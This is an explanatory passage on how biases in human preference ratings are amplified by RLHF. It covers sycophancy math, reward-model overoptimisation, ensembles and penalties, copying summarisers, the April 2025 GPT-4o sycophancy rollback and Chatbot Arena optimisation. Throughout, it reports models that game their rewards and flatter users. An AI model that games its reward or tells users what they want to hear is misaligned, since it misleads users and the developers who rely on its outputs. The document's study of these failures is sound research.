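To test how swapped labels affect a model's answers, Wu drew 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selected responses. Selecting with that same model raised this score by 0.335 over a single random response, while selecting with the model trained on half-swapped labels barely changed it. The dfferent responses' top score under the half-swapped model still rose steadily as more responses were added, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any 32 of them. A rising reward during selection is therefore not evidence that the answers are improving.

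### What random swapping leaves out

These experiments show how much patternless error a reward model tolerates, but they say much less about heuristic ratings. Random swaps favour neither long answers nor confident ones, so they cannot teach a reward model to prefer either. (With half the labels swapped, the smaller model's rewards still tended to rank longer answers higher, but that tendency must have come from the model or the training process, because the labels no longer carried any information.)

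If raters always chose the more confident answer, their labels would be perfectly consistent, so the reward model could learn a large margin and predict the same raters' new choices very accurately. The highest-scoring of 64 responses would be the most confident one, and a second reward model trained on the same raters' choices would also score it highly. Nobody could detect the problem from the margin or the accuracy. The judge in Wu's selection test has this weakness too, because it was trained on ordinary crowdworkers' choices and may have learned their shortcuts.

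A better test would reverse labels by a rule, for instance whenever the less accurate answer sounds more confident, and score the results against independently checked answers.

### Could strain shift many raters the same way?

Working conditions might also produce shared errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over replies that move on to practical help. The strain might come from distressing conversations in the rating task itself or from other work, such as content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this hypothesis in preference rating.

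Averaging would not remove a bias that strained raters share. Suppose 20% of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall preference then shifts by 3 points, so a pair of replies that would have split raters evenly splits them 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions leaves the shift at 3 points.

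Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its average size. Under the formula Kohli applied to AI judges, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest measurements, though for a different task. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets labelled more than a day apart. The researchers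 suspect that coursework and exams spread the later work out. Circumstances seem to have affected the labels, but they made the students disagree more, while rater-state bias requires people's labels to shift in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to audit finished models with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. They would measure how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers compared with advice or redirection. Under their hypothesis, validation would be unusually strong on the distressing prompts and change little on the neutral ones. Training for general friendliness, as they define it, would make replies warmer on both.

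They have also planned a pilot on three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B but have not reported results. The pilot can only test the measurements, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of the training stages. Even a clear pattern in another model might have a simpler explanation, such as a company that wanted its chatbot to be comforting. Testing the cause would require either an experiment that compares people's ratings under stressful and neutral conditions or records of what individual raters saw and how their choices changed. AI companies and their contractors rarely release such records.

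## How does training turn a small bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour?

If raters slightly prefer one kind of answer, the reward model gives that kind a slightly higher reward. Training then raises the odds of such answers by a factor that grows exponentially with the optimisation strength β. Shapira and colleagues follow this process for sycophancy, from the raters' choices to the trained model's answers. Their analysis assumes unlimited ratings and ideal training, so a bias can grow even when the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly.

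### A 60–40 preference

Suppose many users state a certain false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

Suppose also that the starting model agrees 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The ideal policy weights responses by e^(βr), which multiplies these odds by 1.5^β. With β = 1, the odds rise to 0.64 and the model agrees 39% of the time. With β = 5, they rise to 3.25 and it agrees 76% of the time, which is more often than the raters chose agreement.

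The starting point matters a great deal:

| Starting model agrees | After training with β = 1 | With β = 5 | With β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.15% | 0.75% | 5% |

Training reweights the responses a model already gives, so a model that almost never agrees barely changes at first. At β = 5 the odds of agreement grow 7.6-fold in every row, but odds that started near zero are still very low. A model that is sure of the facts whatever the user says therefore has some protection against the raters' bias, while a model that wavers picks it up quickly. But at β = 20, even the model in the bottom row would agree 77% of the time.

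### The general formula

Real answers differ in many ways besides agreement, and their rewards vary accordingly. The first theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers this general case. Let g be any feature of a response, for instance 1 if it agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. Then:

change in the average of g = covariance(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average on the right are both taken over the starting model's responses. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so training makes a feature more common if the starting model's responses with that feature tend to have a larger weight e^(βr) than those without it.

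The proof starts from the trained model's average of g, which is the starting model's average of g × e^(βr) divided by its average of e^(βr). Subtracting the starting model's average of g leaves the covariance of g and e^(βr), divided by the average of e^(βr). In the example with β = 5, the weights e^(βr) are 7.59 for agreement and 1 for correction. Their average is 2.98 and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 6.59 = 1.38. The quotient is 0.465, so agreement rises from 30% to 76%.

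A developer can therefore estimate the effect before training by sampling responses from the starting model and scoring them. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the same covariance and use it to predict how much reward training can gain. Their estimates usually stabilised with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, although stronger optimisation required more.

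When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in agreement is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward gap). Here p is the starting rate of agreement, and the mean reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. For the example at β = 1, this gives a rise of 8.5 percentage points, close to the exact 9.1. At β = 10 it would put agreement at 115%, so the approximation can't be used when β is large.

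Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response, then:

change in the average of g = N × covariance(g, U^(N−1))

Here only the ranking of the responses matters. In the 60–40 example every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so best-of-4 picks an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four draws agrees, which again happens 76% of the time. A 51–49 preference would give exactly the same result. (Real answers also vary in other qualities that the reward model scores. This mixes up the ranking and leaves a tiny bias with less influence.)

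### When rater bias creates a reward gap

The reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the mean reward gap between the two answers equals the average log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over these pairs, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair.

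A majority preference for agreement is therefore not enough to create a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so very weak optimisation would make the model agree less.

Agreement falls only under very light training. Above a β of about 0.1, it rises instead. At β = 5 the fawning answers have almost disappeared, the merely pleasant ones have become more common, and the model agrees 75% of the time, almost as often as if the fawning answers had never existed. Shapira and colleagues prove in general that most raters can favour agreement while the mean gap is negative, and that the direction of the change can reverse as β grows. A developer who sees less flattery after light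 training therefore can't assume that heavier training will reduce it further.

Raters' choices never fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but a further theorem shows that the gap is still positive if the average log-odds is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If all the probabilities in the 60–40 example lie between 10% and 90%, the reward model is certain to favour agreement if its predictions for these pairs are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

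Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same false belief. The second reason would apply most when people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, but have not tested this. If they are right, the free ratings that companies collect from users are particularly risky to train on.

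### Evidence from real reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an unjustified challenge. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored the replies with three reward models trained on human preferences, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

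The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and this share was similar for all three models regardless of size. On the remaining prompts the correcting replies had the higher average, so human ratings often do push a model towards the truth.

The team then used best-of-N to select ordinary replies from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

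The best-of-N result is fairly convincing, because a gap measured on staged replies predicted what happened with natural ones. The 30–40% figure is less certain, because the instructions to support the user may also have made the replies warmer or more assertive, and the team did not control for length or sentiment. The experiment also began with finished reward models, so it did not test whether biased raters produce a biased reward.

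*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured both the bias in human ratings and the change in the model's behaviour after training. In its data on summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries that raters preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. After reinforcement learning, the model's summaries were about twice as long as before. Raters also slightly preferred summaries that copied from the post, and after training the longest copied passage also doubled in length.

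Another result from the same study doesn't fit the explanation that training amplifies rater bias. In data from conversations with an assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the model's answers were lists. The raters showed no preference for lists, so the reward models must have learned to reward them in some other way. An exaggerated habit in a trained model therefore doesn't prove that raters slightly preferred it.

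### How far can a developer push?

The classic measurements of what happens under stronger optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

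The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They measured the push by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

(The coefficients are α and β in the original paper, but β already has another meaning here.) Broadly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at d = a / (2b) for best-of-N and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

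For example, with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-N does best at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 draws. The form of the best-of-N curve was chosen using data from up to 1,000 draws, and the curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

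Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, then choosing the highest-scoring answers partly means choosing those whose noise happens to be high. Under fairly mild assumptions about the noise, this makes the gain in the gold score smaller than the gain in the proxy score but never turns it into a loss. They attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, but an optimised model can produce answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

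### What later work has changed

The rise and fall also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found in reinforcement learning also fits results from direct methods such as Direct Preference Optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds reward hacking in reinforcement learning, direct methods and best-of-N selection.

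Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(min(ln M, K))

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, raising it further brings no more gain and risks a loss. The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and ln M only doubles over that range. So with 500 times as much data, a developer can allow about twice the KL divergence and, by the formula, get about 1.4 times the gain. A curve in √(ln M) fitted the measured peaks closely, but one in ln M fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

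Monteiro Paes and colleagues corrected another part of the theory. Earlier work treated the reward gain as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but they showed that this is exact only in special cases, such as normally distributed rewards. They calculated the true limit on the gain for two tasks and found that best-of-N came close to it, while three common training algorithms fell well short. A real training run may therefore fall short of the 76% in the example above.

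The more strongly training favours high-reward responses, the more it amplifies mistakes in the reward. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the response gets e^β times the weight it should have, where β is the strength of that preference. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5.

However, the two experiments with gold models leave out the errors of human raters, because an AI model supplied the "correct" labels. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. In the terms defined earlier, their curves show where human reward peaks when the proxy mispredicts the raters, but not where true reward peaks when the raters are wrong.

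The difference is large in the 60–40 example. The proxy predicts the raters perfectly there, so human reward keeps rising, without a peak, however hard the developer optimises. Meanwhile, accuracy about the false belief falls from the first step.

### Pushing less hard

Developers can strengthen the KL penalty or stop training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, both had the same effect on the gold score, which depended only on how far the model had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

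A weaker push does help against a weak bias. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60–40 and a real virtue, such as answering the question the user asked, 90–10, and the starting model shows each of them 30% of the time. With β = 1, agreement rises to 39% and the virtue to 79%. With β = 5, they reach 76% and nearly 100%. The weaker push therefore keeps most of the gain in the virtue and avoids most of the rise in agreement.

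This works even if nobody knows what the bias is, as long as the bias is weaker than the preferences worth keeping. That is risky to assume when ratings are hasty. Crowdworkers, for example, missed most of the factual errors in confident answers, so they may prefer confidence more strongly than accuracy. To choose when to stop, developers also need a measure of quality that doesn't share the raters' bias, such as a set of answers that experts have checked, because more ratings from the same people would keep favouring further training.

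Another option is to collect new ratings during training and refit the reward model to the answers the model now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run of total distance d into k such rounds adds b × d × ln k to the gain, if a and b stay constant and the new labels are right. New ratings can correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but raters who liked flattery in the first round will probably still like it.

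### Combining several reward models

Developers can also average several reward models, hoping that each makes different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared groups of five with a single model. When the five were pretrained separately, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

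But the summaries still doubled in length, and the assistant filled its answers with lists, because all five reward models favoured these features. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure with several AI evaluators judging solutions to school mathematics problems. Late in training, their combined reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

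Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the result of training approaches what the members' average reward would produce. This explains why ensembles help and why their benefit is limited, since the result will still be biased if that average is biased.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound how much an ensemble's average score can overstate the quality of the highest-scoring of N responses. Ignoring any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, the bound is √(2v × ln N), where v reflects the variance of the averaged error. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli measured for AI judges, adding more evaluators cannot reduce the variance below 39% of a single evaluator's, or the bound below 62%.

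A developer also cannot find an error that all the ensemble's members share by looking for disagreement among them. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to the true quality of each response and subtracting the same amount from every member's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores could therefore mean that flattering answers are good or that every member overrates flattery, and only evidence from outside the ensemble can show which is true. An ensemble doesn't require developers to know the bias in advance, but it works only if the members don't share that bias, and reward models trained on the same ratings usually do.

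### Correcting for length

If developers know which feature raters overvalue, they can subtract its effect from the reward during training. Length is the easiest feature to correct for because a computer can count words. The simplest correction deducts a fixed amount per word. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to learn how reward varies with length, since the relation may not be linear. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) discourages the reward model from relying on length during that model's own training, and reports better results than with a plain length penalty.

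Correcting for a feature such as length requires knowing how much raters like it for its own sake, because a correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes the reward for useful extra information. A length correction also leaves every other shortcut in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation in direct methods and might have made it worse.

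### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, it subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

If this value is negative, the penalty is zero. In the 60–40 example, the penalty is 0.405 at any β, which cancels the reward gap exactly and leaves agreement at the starting 30%. The researchers prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the result of ordinary training among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model did. The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any the starting model already had. The researchers have not tried this exact version in practice.

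Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a correction to the reward. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and selected the answer with the highest reward from N candidates, with N up to 32. With the ordinary reward, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew, but with the corrected reward it followed the opinion less.

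The method requires labelled examples of sycophancy and access to the reward model's internals. The probe can also make mistakes, and a model trained with it may learn to exploit them, just as it exploits the reward model's. Papadatos and Freedman left for later work the question of how much the method harms other qualities of the answers.

The hardest part of the problem also doesn't arise with poems, because liking a poem is not a factual error. On factual questions, a penalty for agreement should apply only when the belief is false, so someone has to establish which beliefs are false. Hasty raters lacked this knowledge, and a developer who had it could also use it to correct the ratings.

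## What have models learned from shortcuts in their ratings?

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object comes from an early test of learning from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked non-experts to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and needed feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the hand's behaviour by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. This was easy to fix because the raters lacked one piece of information and the researchers knew which. With language models, it has usually been harder to tell what the raters missed, or whether they missed anything.

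### Summaries that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from the labelling company Scale AI saw four summaries of each text and picked the best. The main models each learned from about 60,000 of these choices. The researchers asked for useful summaries that stated the important points accurately. They told raters to mark down anything that was not in the text, but did not tell them to mark down copying.

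The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred the even cruder method of repeating the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

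The model copied selectively. Its summaries of Reddit posts opened with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". But GPT-2 already skipped greetings before it was trained on the ratings, so it may not have learned this from them.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any training on ratings, those summaries were accurate, and raters rewarded them. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves:

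| Model | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on ratings | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate, then on ratings | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased often made mistakes, such as swapping names or running separate sentences together, so raters who picked a copied summary were usually picking an accurate one.

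But accuracy doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries, which the researchers thought were also accurate and conveyed the overall message better. Their other interpretation is that raters were checking for copying because it is quick. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

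Both interpretations may be right. Raters can see in seconds that a sentence also appears in the source, but they need much longer to decide whether a paraphrase is faithful. This shortcut tests accuracy quite well, but it doesn't test whether the summary covers what matters, which is most of a summary's purpose.

Nobody watched the raters work, so the shortcut is an inference from their choices. The agreement figures give that inference a little support. When researchers and raters chose among four summaries of the same Reddit posts, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%. Guessing would give 25%. If the raters had shared the researchers' standard but been careless, they should have agreed with the researchers more often than with one another. That happened on a simpler task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, where two researchers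 agreed 62% of the time, two raters 38%, and a researcher and a rater 44%. On Reddit posts, the raters seem to have had a standard of their own. This evidence is weak because the 8-point difference between 46% and 38% is not much larger than its margin of error, and the paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, which contradicts its appendix.

Judged by its ratings alone, this project would have looked very successful. The researchers became suspicious partly because a small model was beating human writers 96% of the time, so they measured how much it copied. Collecting ratings while the model trained had made the problem harder to catch, since each batch had to come back in about 30 minutes. The researchers often noticed lapses in rating quality only after a training run had finished.

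Later evidence suggests that the raters had some reason to prefer the opening sentences of news articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used raters with far more training, and they also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, with average scores of 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7. The opening sentences were 50% longer, which explained some of the gap, and adjusting for length reduced their score to 5.68. The researchers then examined 20 cases in which a rater had strongly favoured the opening. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained something that was not in the article. News sites write these summaries for people who have already seen the headline, but the dataset omits headlines.

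For Reddit posts, raters in 2019 preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time, while raters in 2020 gave simple copying poor marks. This change makes the Reddit results the better evidence of a shortcut. But the two years are not fully comparable, because the 2020 team had also removed very short human summaries, which tended to be bad, from the dataset.

### Better-trained raters

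To get better ratings, Stiennon and colleagues hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. New raters practised on examples, some of which immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, raters had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers held video calls to discuss disagreements. They also dismissed the weakest performers. The team stopped collecting ratings during training and instead sent raters large batches of summaries to judge.

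Stiennon and colleagues report neither the hourly wage nor the time per comparison. They mention "thousands of labeler hours" for a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. If the total were 3,000 hours, each comparison would have taken just under three minutes on average. Raters were paid by the hour, so they earned no more by rushing, but they still had to meet a minimum speed.

On a test set of paired summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are much higher than those from 2019, partly because raters now chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing would give 50% agreement. The more important change is that raters now agreed with researchers as often as researchers agreed with one another. Across all the training comparisons, the team estimated that raters and researchers agreed about 73% of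 the time.

The resulting models were much better, at least according to the raters. About 70% of the time, raters preferred summaries from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the users' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size that had only imitated human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model also copied slightly less after training on ratings, with 46% of the word pairs in its summaries appearing in the post in the same order, down from 49%.

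The models did learn to write longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer, and drifted to the longest length the researchers allowed. After a statistical correction for length, the 70% fell to 65%, so most of the improvement did not depend on length. The preference for longer summaries was not obviously a mistake, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage was closely related to raters' scores for overall quality.

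However, the reward model favoured longer summaries more than the raters did. The team had people improve existing summaries, then asked other people to compare the two versions. When the improvement made a summary longer, both people and the larger reward model preferred the improved version about 89% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, people still preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model did only about 65% of the time. The reward model had therefore exaggerated the raters' preference for length before the policy began to optimise for it, and reinforcement learning can amplify even a small preference.

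Stronger optimisation led to garbled summaries that raters disliked. One Reddit user, aged 28, asked whether it was too late to start gymnastics, and a heavily optimised policy's summary of the post ended with a rude demand to change some "policy". The reward model had wrongly predicted that raters would like such summaries. Showing the summaries to the same people was enough to catch this error, which was not true of the copying in 2019.

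### Did the better ratings cause the improvement?

The two projects make a poor before-and-after experiment on the quality of ratings, because so much else changed between them. The later models had up to nearly nine times as many parameters. The researchers had also filtered the posts, altered the training algorithm and switched to batches, and they began reinforcement learning from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries.

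That starting point could explain most of the fall in copying. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same thing in 2019 with their original raters, and the share of copied sentences dropped from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. The raters still preferred the version that copied more, by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news. The shortcut was still in the ratings, but a model that rarely copied to begin with mostly did not learn it. This fits the earlier finding that training takes a long time to make a rare behaviour common.

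The blogger nostalgebraist raised a further objection in *on learning to summarize* (2020). The people who judged the final summaries seem to have been the same people whose choices trained the model, and a model trained on someone's preferences should be expected to please that person. The researchers agreed with the raters on 73% of the final comparisons, so the raters' verdicts were not unique to them. This only partly answers the objection, because the researchers had also taught the raters what to like.

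Leaving out the ratings of people who agreed less often with the researchers did not improve the reward model. These people had already passed the training and the checks, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of careless raters. But it suggests that, once raters meet a certain standard, a developer may gain more from keeping extra ratings than from being strict about who supplied them.

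Isolating the effect of better ratings would require training the same model on hurried and on careful ratings of the same summaries, which neither project did. Together, the projects show that careful instruction can bring raters close to a researcher's standard, and they make it plausible that better ratings helped, but they don't show how much of the final improvement came from those ratings.

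### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By the company's own count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

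The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

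Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 higher. If the primary reward gets 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal gets 20%, the honest answer is ahead by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.1. Suppose also that the starting model flatters 30% of the time. With an optimisation strength of β = 10, the ideal policy flatters about 5% of the time under the first set of weights and 54% under the second, although only the weights differ. A developer could make this mistake while believing that it had only added a little information about what people like.

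OpenAI's checks before release disagreed. The automated test results looked good, and users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results. None of the tests that could decide a release measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call."

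An A/B test of this kind is a weak check on a model trained to please users. OpenAI's tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they measured much the same approval that the new reward signal was meant to increase. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test as well. The expert testers were useful because they judged whether the model behaved as the company said it should, rather than whether users liked it. They had no numbers to compare with the A/B results, which may be why their view did not prevail.

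In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good.

OpenAI's account of this episode is more cautious than the common claim that it proves thumbs-up ratings made a model sycophantic. The company called its explanation an early assessment, named several changes that "may have played a part", and said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also thinks that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It has some evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse in particular cases, but none that it does so broadly. OpenAI could have measured the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings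 by retraining the model without them and keeping the other changes, but it published no such comparison, and only it has the data to make one. These ratings probably contributed, since experiments have found that people like agreeable replies, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

### Chatbot Arena as a target

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site launched in 2023, ask a question and vote between answers from two anonymous models. The organisers use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the votes into a score for each model. They meant the site to measure models, but a company that wants a high ranking can also optimise its models for the votes. It can train on the published votes and questions, or test several versions of a model on the site and release the one that scores highest.

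The organisers have long known that voters respond to presentation. In August 2024 they introduced a correction called style control, which accounts for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, so that a model gets less credit for votes that these features can explain. Style control has the same limits as other corrections for length.

In early April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, entered the rankings in second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report from that spring, says users were confused because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. The likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the one it had released to the public.

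Surge AI, which sells data labelling and so has an interest in criticising free votes, gives an example of that version's style. Someone asked the model what time it was and got a reply full of bullet points, bold text and emojis that avoided the question. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. That figure is hard to interpret because two careful people often disagree about which of two answers is better. The researchers in the summarisation project disagreed with one another 27% of the time, even though they had defined the task themselves.

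The episode suggests that a company can gain votes by changing a model's manner, but it is weaker evidence than the summarisation studies because it isn't clear from Meta's phrase what the company trained the model on. It may have been votes, Meta's own ratings or instructions about style. Surge AI says that Meta tuned the model specifically to dominate the leaderboard, but that is an inference about motive.

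### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from 2 million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before Llama 4's release. They argue that testing many versions and publishing only the best score gives a company a flattering result. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the rankings.

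The organisers, who now call the site Arena, replied that their policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. They say large companies test more because they build more models. Arena also says that luck in early testing fades as new votes come in. By its estimate, picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes raises the score by about 11 points, which would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%. Arena objects that a larger figure of 100 points or more comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose the amount of variation themselves.

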